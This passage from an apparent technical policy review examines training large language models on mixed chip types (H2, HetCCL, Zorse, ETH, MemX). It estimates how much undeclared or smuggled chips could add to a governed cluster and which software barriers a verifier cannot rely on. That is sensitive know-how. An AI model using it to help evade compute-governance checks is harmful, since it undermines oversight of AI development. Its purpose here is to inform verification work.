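In the runs with larger batches, the batch grew in proportion to the number of chips. In the other runs, it stayed at two million tokens, the batch size each group had used when training alone.

The formula can account for nearly all of the difference. Suppose the three-chip cluster ran four parallel pipelines, as A and B did alone, and each kind of chip filled 16 stages, for 48 stages per pipeline. Two million tokens make about 512 sequences, or 128 microbatches per pipeline. Filling and emptying the pipeline takes as long as processing another 47 microbatches, so the chips do useful work for 128/175, or 73%, of the time. With six million tokens, this rises to 89%. The smaller batch should give 82% of the larger batch's speed, which is what Tang and colleagues measured. For four kinds of chip and 64 stages, the same calculation gives 75%, and the measured value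 is 74%. They do not publish the actual arrangement, so the match may be partly luck.

This loss comes mostly from tripling or quadrupling a cluster without enlarging the batch, and has little to do with the chips being different. By the same arithmetic, 768 identical chips sharing a batch of two million tokens would also lose much of their time. An operator who adds a few ungoverned chips to a large governed cluster would lose much less this way.

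Larger batches bring diminishing returns, but eight million tokens is not unusually large. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Ant Group's Ling-Plus model with batches of up to 8,960 sequences, or about 37 million tokens.

Batch size also affects how much throughput another group adds. Alone, the 256 D chips process about 25,000 tokens per second. Adding them to the other three groups raised throughput by about 10,000 tokens per second (13%) with the fixed batch and about 23,000 (25%) with the enlarged batches.

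### Balance mattered more than the link

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of H2 one at a time, on a cluster of 384 A chips and 1,024 B chips, using batches of four million tokens.

| Change | Increase in time per step |
|---|---|
| Uniform pipeline instead of an uneven one | 26.4% |
| Host-mediated TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, instead of device-direct RDMA | 10.1% |
| No splitting of activations among the sending chips | 4.8% |
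| Less overlap between sending and computing | 1.8% |

In a separate test, device-direct transfers averaged about a tenth of TCP's latency. But returning to TCP in the full training run reduced throughput by only 9%, while the uniform pipeline reduced it by 21%. Tang and colleagues explain that chips spend more of their time computing when the model is large, so slower transfers have less effect on throughput.

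The traffic between the two groups was also small. At roughly 200,000 tokens per second, the arithmetic used for HETHUB gives about 3.3 GB/s in each direction, while eight A chips in one server could together send 76 GB/s to B chips.

The uniform pipeline slowed training more than the separate speeds of A and B would suggest. They were almost equally fast alone, but B was using recomputation at the time. Without it, B could process about 192 tokens per second, 1.4 times as many as A. If every stage had the same number of chips and layers, B would wait for A, and a step would take about 29% longer than with a perfect balance, close to the measured 26.4%. Tang and colleagues do not say exactly what "uniform" covers. It may include equal settings for recomputation and tensor parallelism as well as equal layers.

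A verifier would therefore not do much to discourage mixing by forcing the operator to use the slower route through the host. In this test, that route slowed training less than half as much as a poor division of the layers, which software can avoid. The test compared two ways of sending data, probably over the same fast network, so it does not show what would happen if the connection had very little bandwidth. Low bandwidth slowed training considerably in the simulations by Chen and colleagues.

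### Do different chips calculate the same thing?

A mixed cluster is useful only if the model learns as well as it would on one kind of chip. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Chips from different makers add the numbers within a matrix multiplication in different orders, and training involves an enormous number of these sums.

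Tang and colleagues first checked individual operations on each kind of chip. They then trained a model with 20 billion weights for 300 iterations on each kind and compared the loss at every iteration with the loss on an NVIDIA A100. The average difference was 0.391% for chip A, 0.477% for B, 0.584% for C and 1.215% for D, all within the 1.5% limit they had set.

This rules out gross errors, but 300 iterations is very short. At its largest batch size, Ling-Plus would need about 245,000 steps to process its nine trillion training tokens, so the test covers roughly the first 0.1% of such a run. The average does not show whether the gap was growing by the end. Tang and colleagues also do not report how much two A100 runs would differ from each other, so it is hard to judge whether 1.5% is strict or lenient.

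The comparison also tests each kind of chip separately. In a mixed pipeline, one chip's rounding differences pass into the next chip's calculations at every step, and Tang and colleagues do not compare the loss of a mixed run with the loss of an unmixed run. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that joint training remained stable and correct, but on much smaller models, with seven and eight billion weights.

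Before moving Ling-Plus to new hardware, Zeng and colleagues at Ant Group confirmed that basic operations and communication gave consistent results across platforms. After the move, the loss still developed very differently. They had to compare the whole training software module by module, and found discrepancies in tensor parallelism, some communication operations and the gradients of the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that decides which weights to use for each token. They write that such errors can look negligible in isolated tests but add up over many iterations.

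They fixed the problem, though, and finished the model. This suggests that numerical differences require engineering work for each new kind of chip but don't permanently slow training. An operator who adds smuggled chips of the same model as the declared ones avoids even that work.

### Longer runs: together or in turn?

Zeng and colleagues trained Ling-Plus, which has 290 billion weights, on five hardware configurations with peak speeds from 120 to 989 TFLOP/s per chip. The chips almost certainly worked in turn, rather than together as in H2. The report describes "switching" between platforms and "migrating" the training from one to another, and never describes different makers' chips sharing a step. It also includes a method that lets faster and slower machines train at their own pace, but Zeng and colleagues do not say that the main run used it across makers.

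Ling-Plus is good evidence that one model can pass between different makers' chips during training, at least after careful alignment. It provides little evidence about how efficient it is to mix chips. The report lists nearly identical test scores for two of the devices, such as 82.33 and 82.52 on the MMLU knowledge test, but does not explain whether these come from two trained versions or from one model run on two kinds of chip.

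Ant's next generation of models does not fill the gap. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on Ling 2.0, describes a "heterogeneous" pipeline for its trillion-weight model, but the word refers to differences between the model's blocks. The baseline for its speed measurements was a cluster of 2,016 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs.

A better candidate is Aquila2-70B-Expr, an experimental model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In the April 2024 release notes for its training software, BAAI announced that it had trained the model on a single cluster of NVIDIA chips and chips from the Chinese maker Iluvatar. The notes do not give the length of that run. In *Aquila2 Technical Report*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that the same model was trained on NVIDIA's A100 and A800 chips. The two accounts may refer to different runs. In the report, the model's loss curve has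 more early spikes than that of a smaller sister model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the spikes to poor training data rather than to the chips.

The clearest example of a long run that used different kinds of chips at the same time comes partly from H2's laboratory. *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 100 billion weights for 33 days on up to nine clusters with more than 10,000 chips. The paper does not name the makers, but dividing each cluster's peak speed by its number of chips gives about 220 to 512 TFLOP/s, so the chips were not all alike. Coordinating the clusters took less than 6% of the training time.

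In Di-PS, each cluster trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging weights with the others, whereas H2 passes every microbatch through several kinds of chip. The 6% figure leaves out any learning lost when the copies drift apart between exchanges, so it does not measure the efficiency lost by mixing chips. But the run shows that different kinds of chip can contribute to one large model for a month, which a test of 300 iterations could not establish. The published evidence on model quality under H2's tighter mixing, in which several makers' chips share every step, still comes from much shorter runs or lacks detail.

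## HetCCL and an AMD–NVIDIA test: moving data between makers' chips

HETHUB and H2 depended on software that carries data from one maker's chips to another's. Two papers from 2026 study that software. Wang and colleagues built HetCCL, a communication library for clusters with chips from several makers, and tested it on chips from four makers. Hu and colleagues, at the company Zettabyte AI, trained two small models on a server of NVIDIA chips joined to a server of AMD chips. In the best cases, data moved between chips from different makers almost as fast as between chips from the same maker. Training sped up much less than the transfers did, because the chips spend most of their time computing.

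Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), at Seoul National University, Samsung Research and the company Moreh, developed a separate library, also called HetCCL, that joins only NVIDIA's and AMD's chips.

### Why the makers' libraries are incompatible

A collective operation works only if every chip in it runs matching software. In an all-reduce with NVIDIA's library, NCCL, each chip runs a program called a kernel, which copies incoming data and adds it to the chip's own. All the kernels must split the data, pass the pieces around and signal that a piece has arrived in the same way.

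*The Landscape of GPU-Centric Communication* (2024) notes that AMD's library, RCCL, uses the same commands as NVIDIA's NCCL. This makes it easy to move a training program from one maker's chips to the other's, but not to run it on both at once. Each maker's compiler produces kernels that run only on that maker's chips, and each library manages memory and timing through its own maker's system software.

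The frameworks engineers use to write training programs have the same limit. *KAITIAN* (2025), an earlier attempt to join makers' libraries, notes that the main frameworks support one communication library per training job. *torchcomms*, a new communication layer for PyTorch, lists jobs that span several makers' chips as a design goal. But according to Kim and colleagues, engineers still have to choose a single maker's library when they build a program with it.

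The hardware is much less of an obstacle. An RDMA network card can read and write any memory that the host has registered with it, and Kim and colleagues found that the receiving side does not need information about which maker's chip sent the data. They also did not have to convert the data or change the makers' drivers. Engineers can therefore remove software incompatibilities, so a verifier should not treat them as a safeguard. Preventing chips from exchanging data with unknown devices would require a mechanism designed for that purpose.

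### Two routes between chips

Gloo and OpenMPI, older libraries designed for ordinary processors, use the host-mediated route. The makers' own libraries can use the device-direct one.

Like the device-direct route, HetCCL keeps data out of host memory. As in the host-mediated route, the hosts' processors set up the connections, start each transfer and check that it has finished. Every server has an ordinary processor that can do this, whichever accelerators it contains, so engineers don't have to write transfer kernels for each maker's chip.

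| Route | Path of the data | What controls the transfer | Extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-mediated (Gloo, OpenMPI) | Chip, host memory, network, host memory, chip | Host processor | One between chip and host at each end |
| Device-direct, one maker (NCCL, RCCL) | Chip, network, chip | Mainly the chip | One within chip memory at each end |
| Device-direct, several makers (HetCCL) | Chip, network, chip | Host processor | One within chip memory at each end |

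The "mainly the chip" entry, which follows Wang and colleagues, is a simplification. According to *An Extensible Software Transport Layer for GPU Networking* (2025), in the makers' own libraries the chip's kernel adds and copies data while the host's processor issues the RDMA command. The host therefore has some part in all three designs, even when it never holds the data.

HetCCL's remaining copies take little time because accelerators have very fast memory. The sending chip copies data into an area reserved for the network card, and the receiving chip copies it out. In 2-gigabyte transfers, the two copies between chip and host took on average more than 3.8 times as long as these two copies within chip memory. HetCCL also cuts large messages into pieces, so that a chip can copy one piece while the network card sends another.

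### An all-reduce across two groups

Such transfers are enough for pipeline parallelism, but data parallelism needs an all-reduce. HetCCL builds one from operations already in each maker's library, plus transfers between the groups.

Suppose group A has two chips from one maker and group B has two from another. Each chip holds a list of two gradients: (1, 10) and (2, 20) in group A, and (3, 30) and (4, 40) in group B.

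1. Each group adds up its own lists with its maker's library. Group A gets (3, 30) and group B gets (7, 70).
2. B sends its 7 to A, and A sends its 30 to B.
3. A adds 3 and 7 to get 10. B adds 30 and 70 to get 100.
4. The groups exchange these results, and every chip ends up with (10, 100).

Each group has sent two numbers across the boundary, as many as the list contains, and would send the same amount if it had 1,000 chips. The amount depends on the number of groups, not the number of chips, so the earlier estimate for Llama 2 70B of 140 GB in each direction per step also applies to this design.

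The third step is the difficult one, because adding numbers on a chip requires a kernel, and some makers don't give outsiders the tools to write one. HetCCL avoids the problem by sending the 7 to a chip in group A other than the one that holds the 3. The maker's library can then add the two numbers as it would any others held by two of its own chips. Wang and colleagues observe that new makers supply a communication library more often than a full set of programming tools, so this method works with a wider range of chips. Under this method, each maker's library also handles only sums among its own chips, which matters for the later question of whether governed chips could refuse to take part.

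### How fast the transfers are

Wang and colleagues tested NVIDIA's A800 and chips from three makers they do not name. They estimated latency and bandwidth from how transfer times grew with message size. HetCCL's latency was 0.10 to 0.40 milliseconds, compared with 1.73 milliseconds for Gloo. The makers' own libraries had latencies of 0.05 to 0.18 milliseconds between chips of the same kind.

All of these delays are small for pipeline parallelism. In the HETHUB example, each server spent about 350 milliseconds on a microbatch, and Gloo's latency is 0.5% of that.

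The paper's abstract reports that HetCCL has 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo, but its evaluation reports more than 6 times, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from a test the paper describes, of single transfers between NVIDIA's chips and one other maker's. The Gloo baseline already used RDMA between the two hosts, so HetCCL's advantage does not come from a faster network protocol.

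Collective operations varied more. The tests used two servers, and the slower maker's chips limit the exchange, so the natural baseline is the bandwidth that maker's own library achieved. All-gather, which only moves data, reached 85.7% to 97.8% of that baseline. All-reduce reached at most 70.8%, so it took at least 1.4 times as long.

Most of the all-reduce penalty probably comes from building the operation from several steps, and little from differences between chips. Wang and colleagues also split four identical NVIDIA servers into two groups and ran HetCCL's method between them. All-gather reached 97.4% of NCCL's bandwidth, but all-reduce reached only 59.1%.

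Kim and colleagues report no comparable penalty. With their library, an all-reduce across both makers' chips ran about as fast as the slower of the two makers' own libraries allowed. The library includes separate kernels for each maker's chips, which is practical for NVIDIA and AMD because NCCL and RCCL have similar structures. However, their NVIDIA chips had old PCIe connections, which may have been slow enough to hide any delay from extra steps.

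### Faster transfer and faster training

When Wang and colleagues replaced Gloo with HetCCL, training throughput rose by 9.98% for a three-billion-weight Llama 3 model and by 20.38% for an eight-billion-weight one. The paper's headline figure of 16.9% is the 20.38% gain expressed as time saved per step. The smaller model ran on one NVIDIA server with eight chips and one server with 16 chips from another maker, and the larger model ran on two servers of each kind. Only pipeline traffic passed between the two makers' chips.

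These gains show how little of the time went on waiting for data. If transfers became six times as fast and each step became 16.9% shorter, the chips had been waiting for transfers during about a fifth of the step:

0.169 ÷ (1 − 1/6) ≈ 0.20

For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 11%. Even instantaneous transfers would have raised throughput by only about 25% for the larger model and 12% for the smaller one. The results also suggest that an operator who had to return to the host-mediated route would lose 9% to 17% of throughput. Tang and colleagues lost 9% when they switched H2 back to TCP.

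A separate experiment allows an estimate of mixing efficiency. It used servers with eight chips each, from NVIDIA and one other maker, to train the eight-billion-weight model. Two servers of each kind together ran 56% faster than the two NVIDIA servers alone and 64% faster than the other two alone. If the NVIDIA pair's speed is 1, the mixed cluster's is 1.56 and the other pair's is 1.56 ÷ 1.64, or 0.95. Therefore:

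1.56 ÷ (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.80

The mixing efficiency was about 80%. If an operator had declared only the NVIDIA servers, adding the undeclared ones would make training 56% faster, compared with 95% if mixing were perfectly efficient.

Some of that loss would probably have occurred with identical chips. One server of each kind took only 7.6% longer per step than two NVIDIA servers, which implies an efficiency of about 95% if a single server works at half the speed of a pair. The batch size stayed at 512 as the cluster grew, and H2's results show how much a fixed batch can slow a larger cluster. Going from four mixed servers to eight raised throughput by at most 51%. Wang and colleagues did not train this model on four servers of one kind, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from mixing chips and how much from adding servers. The paper is also inconsistent about whose chips were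 combined with NVIDIA's. Its appendix lists the third maker's, but one passage in the text names the first maker's.

Kim and colleagues define efficiency in the same way and report about 90% on average and 97% at best. They used eight NVIDIA V100s and eight AMD Radeon Pro W7800s to train models with up to three billion weights. They used data parallelism across the two makers' chips, which therefore took part in the same collective operations throughout training. Efficiency hardly changed when they switched to the fully sharded variant, which also exchanges weights. Some of the mixed runs by Wang and colleagues on eight-chip servers also had no pipeline, so data parallelism must have crossed between makers in those runs. These results weaken the assumption that only pipeline traffic can cross between makers, at least for small models on a fast network.

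These results also depended on how work was divided between the chips. The V100s trained about twice as fast as the AMD chips, although their peak speed is only 24% higher. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to AMD's less mature software. They measured each chip's actual speed in a short trial and gave the faster chips a larger share of the batch. This raised throughput by 22% for the smallest model and 8% for the largest, where communication took up more of each step.

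They also tested model quality by training a one-billion-weight model for 1,000 steps on NVIDIA chips, on AMD chips and on both together. The final losses differed by less than 0.7%. H2 lacks this direct comparison between mixed and unmixed training, but its model was a hundred times larger.

### Eight NVIDIA chips and eight AMD chips

Hu and colleagues used much newer hardware, with eight NVIDIA H200s in one server and eight AMD MI325Xs in another. They trained LLaMA-8B and Qwen2-7B, each as a two-stage pipeline with one stage on each maker's chips. The NVIDIA chips held 17 of LLaMA's 32 layers and 16 of Qwen's 28.

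With device-direct transfer, the mixed system reached 98.2% of the NVIDIA baseline's throughput for LLaMA and 94.4% for Qwen. It was faster than the AMD baseline by 0.9% for LLaMA and 2.3% for Qwen. Each baseline used one server, so the mixed system had twice as many chips as either. The paper does not specify whether these figures are totals or averages per chip, and the result means something different in each case.

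They are almost certainly averages per chip. If they were totals, 16 chips would have trained more slowly than eight, and Hu and colleagues could hardly conclude, as they do, that their method effectively combines the two makers' chips. They also say they chose the division of layers to maximise throughput per GPU. The mixed cluster's figure falls between those for its two groups, as an average should.

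| Model | Mixing efficiency if figures are per chip | Mixing efficiency if figures are totals |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 99.5% | 50% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.2% | 49% |

If the results are read as per-chip figures, adding the AMD server made training 1.96 times as fast as on the NVIDIA server alone for LLaMA, and 1.89 times as fast for Qwen. The "98%" in the abstract compares the mixed system with NVIDIA chips alone, so it is not the mixing efficiency, though the two happen to be close.

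The test conditions were favourable. The two makers' chips were almost equally fast, with the AMD chips at 97% of NVIDIA's speed for LLaMA and 92% for Qwen, so dividing the layers almost evenly worked well. The models were small, and each server had eight network cards with a combined capacity of about 400 GB/s. LLaMA-8B passes 4,096 activations per token, or 8,192 bytes, from layer to layer. Even if each of the 16 chips had sustained 1,000 TFLOP/s, a generous assumption, the link between the AMD and NVIDIA chips would have carried less than 3 GB/s in each direction, under 1% of its capacity. The test therefore provides no evidence about how well training would work over a slow link.

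Hu and colleagues also tried host-mediated transfer through Gloo. In one version, each chip had its own network card, Gloo carried only the pipeline traffic between different makers' chips, and the makers' libraries handled the rest. They describe this as substantially slower than device-direct transfer and attribute the slowdown to copying between chip and host. Since so little data passed between makers, the chips were probably waiting for each copy to finish rather than running out of bandwidth. H2 slowed down much less when it sent data through the host, so the penalty seems to depend heavily on how well the software overlaps copying with computing. A verifier therefore couldn't rely on the penalty, because the operator's engineers might reduce it by improving their software.

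Over the 500 iterations of each test, throughput stayed steady and the mixed system's loss curves closely matched those of the single-maker runs. Hu and colleagues kept tensor and data parallelism within each maker's group because they expected collective operations across makers to cause unpredictable delays. The tests used only two servers, so they don't show how the method would behave in a cluster of hundreds, where failures and uneven delays are more common.

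### The engineering effort

Training often hung while Hu and colleagues were developing their system. It ran reliably only after extensive debugging, even though NCCL and RCCL accept similar commands. In their view, shared commands are far from enough to make mixed training work.

HetCCL has more than 30,000 lines of code and supports chips from eight makers, though the tests cover only four of them. It relies entirely on the makers' libraries to handle failures. Long runs on large clusters must recover from many hardware faults, so an operator would need to add more failure handling.

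Even a single maker's chips can need a great deal of tuning. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta's engineers improved communication on AMD's MI350X, where RCCL had been half as fast as NCCL. They brought it to within 10% to 15% of NCCL's performance, enough for large-scale training of Meta's recommendation models. Meta (2026) has released an enhanced version of RCCL that works with PyTorch's new communication layer, so engineers can use the same commands for either maker's chips, though using both in one job is a separate problem.

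Tom's Hardware's *HetCCL makes clustered Nvidia and AMD AI accelerators play nice*, an article on Kim and colleagues' library, points out that training programs also contain a lot of non-communication code written and tuned for particular chips. A common communication library does not change that code. The article also expresses doubt that many data centres will mix makers, because choosing a maker means choosing its software, and administrators prefer to maintain one system.

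An operator who wants to mix different makers' chips can now use FlagCX, a free library from the open-source project FlagOS. FlagCX's design resembles HetCCL's. Its documentation covers eleven makers' communication libraries and lists all but Huawei's HCCL as supported in mixed clusters, though with a few operations missing. The listing shows which operations the software supports, but not how fast or how reliably they run in a large cluster.

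## Zorse, ETH and MemX: old and new chips in one run

Many ungoverned chips would be older models or gaming cards, which compute more slowly than the governed chips and usually have less memory. Organisations often keep their older chips. Tao, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Tangram* that each new generation of GPUs roughly doubles speed and memory, but note that earlier generations still offer substantial performance. How much an older chip adds to a training run depends on its speed, memory and the number formats it can use.

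### Speed, memory and number formats

A chip's arithmetic speed determines how much of the work it can take on. *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) lists peak speeds for 16-bit numbers of 989 TFLOP/s for the H100, 312 for the A100, 125 for the V100 and the A10G, and 65 for the T4. The A10G and T4 are cheaper data-centre cards.

A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer state. One layer of Llama 2 70B has about 875 million weights, so it takes 14 GB. A 16 GB V100 could hold one such layer, with little room left for activations.

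Older chips often have plenty of memory relative to their speed, though. *MemX* calculates that NVIDIA's T4, V100 and A100 have about 4 TFLOP/s of peak speed per gigabyte, while the H100 has 12. In a mixed cluster, the new chips may therefore run out of memory first, and old chips can help by holding layers that don't fit on the new ones.

Number formats widen the speed gap. The H100 can do arithmetic directly on 8-bit floating-point numbers, at twice its 16-bit speed, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers. The A100 and V100 can do neither, though they can store 8-bit values and convert them to 16 bits before each calculation, which saves memory but no computing time. If the new chips train in 8-bit, an H100's peak speed rises from about three times an A100's to about six times. Running the whole cluster in 16-bit to suit the old chips would halve the new chips' peak speed,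 and that loss would often exceed what the old chips add. The old and new chips could instead use different formats, but they would round differently, so engineers would have to check that the model still learns properly. Guo and colleagues trained in 16-bit, so their results do not reflect the old chips' lack of 8-bit arithmetic.

### A chip with a third of the speed

Suppose three fast chips train a 60-layer model as a pipeline. Each holds 20 layers and takes 10 milliseconds per layer, so a full pipeline finishes one microbatch every 200 milliseconds. The operator then adds a chip that takes 30 milliseconds per layer.

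- **Equal layers:** Each chip holds 15 layers. The fast chips take 150 milliseconds and the slow one takes 450, so the pipeline finishes a microbatch every 450 milliseconds. Training is less than half as fast as before.
- **A third of the layers:** The slow chip holds 6 layers and each fast chip holds 18. All four take 180 milliseconds, and training is 11% faster than with the three fast chips alone.

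The 11% is all that the slow chip can offer, because it adds a third of a chip's speed to three chips.

Here the unequal division is 2.5 times as fast as the equal one. *Rethinking Dynamic Networks and Heterogeneous Computing with Automatic Parallelization* (2025) reports speedups of 1.74 to 4.69 times for clusters of RTX 4090D gaming cards and V100s, but only 1.01 to 1.03 times for two kinds of chip with similar speeds. These figures may be simulated, since MemX lists the work among simulation-based methods.

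A stage must normally hold at least one whole layer, so some chips are too slow to be useful as separate stages. Suppose the operator had 20 fast chips instead of three, each holding three layers. The pipeline would finish a microbatch every 30 milliseconds, which is how long the slow chip needs for one layer. Adding slow chips as separate stages could not make the pipeline faster, however many the operator added. In general, a chip with 1/k of the fast chips' speed is useless as a separate stage if the fast chips already hold k layers or fewer each.

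Engineers can get around this by putting several slow chips in one stage. If three of them take turns processing microbatches, together they work at the speed of one fast chip. But each chip must store the weights of every layer in the stage, so memory becomes the limit again.

Another solution is to split each layer between old and new chips. *HeterMoE* (2025) describes a system for mixture-of-experts models that runs only the experts on old chips. Experts are blocks of weights that the model selects among for each token. The new chips run the rest of each layer. Activations must then travel between old and new chips in every layer, so this needs a much faster link than a pipeline does.

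### Zorse: unequal stages and borrowed memory

Zorse, Guo and colleagues' system, divides a cluster into groups and uses pipeline parallelism between groups and data parallelism within each group. The groups can have different numbers of chips, and a group can combine several chip generations, with the faster chips processing more of the microbatches.

Zorse saves memory by cutting each group's layers into small portions. It runs all the microbatches through one portion before starting the next, and keeps only those two portions on the chip and the rest in the host's memory. In tests on clusters with one kind of chip, dividing the layers most finely reduced memory use by 40% and throughput by 20%. Copying data to and from the host accounted for at most 3% of lost performance. A verifier therefore can't use the chips' memory alone to calculate the largest model a cluster can train.

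Guo and colleagues compared Zorse with TorchTitan, HexiScale and Cephalo. TorchTitan does not normally allow for different chips, so they adjusted it to divide the layers unevenly. The last column of the table compares Zorse with the fastest of the three for each model.

| Cluster | Chips | Weights in the models | Share of peak speed reached | Zorse's speed relative to the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
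| A | 4 H100, 16 A100 | 7 to 65 billion | 52% to 63% | 1.03 to 2.6 times |
| B | 8 A100, 16 A10G, 16 V100, 24 T4 | 7 to 33 billion | 34% to 43% | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| C | 16 A10G, 16 V100, 96 T4, in two cloud regions | 7 to 33 billion | 15% to 39% | 1.5 to 2.0 times |

In cluster A, Zorse's advantage grew with model size because the H100s had little memory for their speed. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, but the H100s in this cluster had only 94 GB of memory each, compared with 80 GB for the A100s. The other systems therefore could not give the H100s enough layers to keep them busy.

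These speed-ups compare software on the same chips, so they do not show how much the old chips contributed. They also depend on how good the competing software was. Tao and colleagues found that Metis, planning software designed for mixed clusters, could produce plans that ran half as fast as those from Aceso, which ignores differences between chips. Aceso did better even on mixed clusters because it had more ways to save memory.

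Guo and colleagues compared the utilisation of each kind of chip in the mixed cluster with its utilisation in a cluster of only that kind, and found the two similar. They do not report how fast the newest chips trained alone, but if the finding holds for cluster A, all 20 chips together would train 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as the four H100s alone. The estimate is a range because the paper implies two different peak speeds for the H100. In a separate scaling test, they started with the slowest chips and added faster ones, the reverse of what an operator with new governed chips and old ungoverned ones would do.

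In the configurations described for these clusters, every data-parallel group contained one kind of chip, even though Zorse allows a group to mix generations. The tests by Kim and colleagues with V100s and AMD chips, which reached about 90% mixing efficiency, are better evidence that different kinds of chips can share a group.

Cluster C shows that a large collection of weak chips may achieve little. Its 128 chips reached a total of 1,549 TFLOP/s with the 33-billion-weight model. Eight A100s running at cluster A's 63% utilisation would match that, although their combined peak speed is only a quarter of cluster C's. No chip in cluster C had more than 24 GB of memory, and the link between the two regions was slow.

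*HARP* (2025) directly compares a mixed cluster with a uniform one. The mixed cluster had 93% of the uniform cluster's peak speed and reached 82.7% of its throughput. Unless the paper had already adjusted for the difference in peak speed, the mixed cluster used its chips 89% as efficiently. In another test, a mixed cluster beat all the uniform ones because it had more total memory. These tests replaced some chips with others, so they don't measure the gain from adding old chips to an existing cluster.

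### ETH: dividing the data instead of the layers

A model has a limited number of layers, so dividing them according to speed is imprecise. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 40-layer model in eight stages of five layers each, where moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20%. A training batch usually contains far more examples than the model has layers, so examples can be divided more precisely. The ETH system runs several complete pipelines side by side, each with its own copy of the model, and gives the slower ones fewer examples. Processing fewer examples doesn't change how much memory a pipeline needs, so ETH can match each pipeline's work to its speed without moving layers.

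Yu and colleagues tested ETH on three versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, in pairs. The B2 has a peak speed of 376 TFLOP/s and 64 GB of memory, the B3 has 313 TFLOP/s and 64 GB, and the B4 has 280 TFLOP/s and 32 GB. ETH trained 1.20 to 1.84 times as fast as Metis and 1.36 to 2.00 times as fast as HexiScale. On clusters of A100s and RTX 3090 gaming cards, it was 1.41 to 1.73 times as fast as Metis.

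The paper presents all of these as measurements on real hardware with up to 1,024 chips. The hypothetical figures come from an analysis of why dividing by layers works poorly. As models grew from 350 million to 175 billion weights, the slowest chip's computing time under Metis rose from 1.27 to 1.87 times the fastest chip's. When Yu and colleagues removed the memory limits from the calculation, the ratio stayed between 1.09 and 1.13. Memory limits were therefore the main cause of the imbalance in the large models.

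No measurement covers the faster chips alone, but one configuration allows an estimate of how much the slower chips add. In a cluster of 32 B2 chips and 32 B4 chips, ETH assigned 680 of the 1,024 examples in each batch to the B2 chips and 344 to the B4 chips. If both groups finished at about the same time, as ETH is designed to achieve, the B4 chips worked at half the speed of the B2 chips. Adding them would then make training about 50% faster than with the B2 chips alone, compared with the 74% expected from the chips' peak speeds. The B4's smaller memory probably explains part of the difference, since its pipeline used smaller microbatches and twice as many stages.

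Only peak speeds are available for the gaming cards. Yu and colleagues give 80 TFLOP/s for the RTX 3090, so adding one for each A100 could increase the A100s' speed by at most 26%. MemX lists the same card at 142 TFLOP/s, which would raise that limit to 46%. A verifier who estimates an operator's capacity from published specifications needs to check that the specifications all measure speed the same way.

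ETH's approach also changes what crosses the boundary link. In the simplest arrangement, each pipeline contains only one kind of chip, so unlike chips exchange gradients but no activations. Yu and colleagues tested this arrangement with A100s and RTX 3090s. It matched the speed of ETH's best plan for two of the five models, but ETH was 1.17 to 1.36 times as fast for the other three. An operator could therefore keep governed and ungoverned chips in separate pipelines with a modest loss of speed. The chips would still need a fast link for the burst of gradients at the end of each step. In these tests, servers with unlike chips were connected at 100 Gb/s.

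Mixing chips did not noticeably affect learning. Yu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-weight model for 2,000 iterations on a mix of B2 and B3 chips and on B3 chips alone, and the losses differed by about 0.1%. The comparison ran longer than H2's 300 iterations, and it includes a mixed run. But the B2 and B3 are versions of the same chip, so the result is only weak evidence about mixing chips from different makers or generations.

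### MemX: when the faster chip has less memory

MemX's chip X, described in the section on H2, trains faster than chip Y but ran out of memory when the researchers divided the model's 32 layers by speed. Training worked with 8 layers on X and 24 on Y, but reached only 55 TFLOP/s. Running alone, X had reached 70 TFLOP/s with its 8 layers and Y had reached 86 with its 24.

MemX adds the two solo speeds and concludes that the pair wasted 65% of its combined 156 TFLOP/s. That is probably too pessimistic. Y was the bottleneck and held three quarters of the layers, so the pair's total speed should have been about a third higher than Y's:

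86 × 32 ÷ 24 ≈ 115 TFLOP/s, or 57 per chip

The measured 55 is close to 57, so it is probably an average per chip. If so, the pair reached 110 TFLOP/s in total, a mixing efficiency of about 70%, and adding X made training 28% faster than with Y alone. The solo speeds also conflict with the paper's statement that X trains about 1.9 times as fast as Y. Even if Y is the faster chip, an equal split would put 14 layers on X, which has room for only about eight. X therefore spent more than half its time waiting.

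Recomputation would not have solved the problem. On a small cluster of V100s and T4s, MemX's two stronger forms of recomputation reduced peak memory by 7.6% and 13.9%, but increased training time by 8.5% and 19.2%. Savings of that size would make room for one or two more layers on X. The tests used a six-layer model, and the savings may be larger in models whose activations take up more of the memory. Moving layers to the host's memory, as Zorse does, would free more space.

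### Giving old chips a separate job

An operator can also benefit from old chips without including them in the main training run. *TIDE* (2026) reports that an H100 served users 6.76 times as fast as an AMD MI250, an older chip, but trained a small model only 2.44 times as fast. Its system therefore uses the H100s to run a large model and the MI250s to train a small "draft" model, which speeds up the large one by guessing its next words. The two groups of chips do not have to keep pace with each other. Preventing governed and ungoverned chips from training together at high speed would not stop an operator from dividing work this way.

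## DiLoCo and INTELLECT-2: groups that exchange data rarely

In most of the systems described so far, groups of chips exchange data at every training step, so one slow link or group delays the whole run. Groups can instead train separately for many steps and combine their results occasionally. In 2023 Google DeepMind published one such method, DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which cut the traffic between groups by a factor of 500. Engineers have since used variants of it to train models with 72 and 107 billion weights over ordinary internet connections or 1 Gb/s links.

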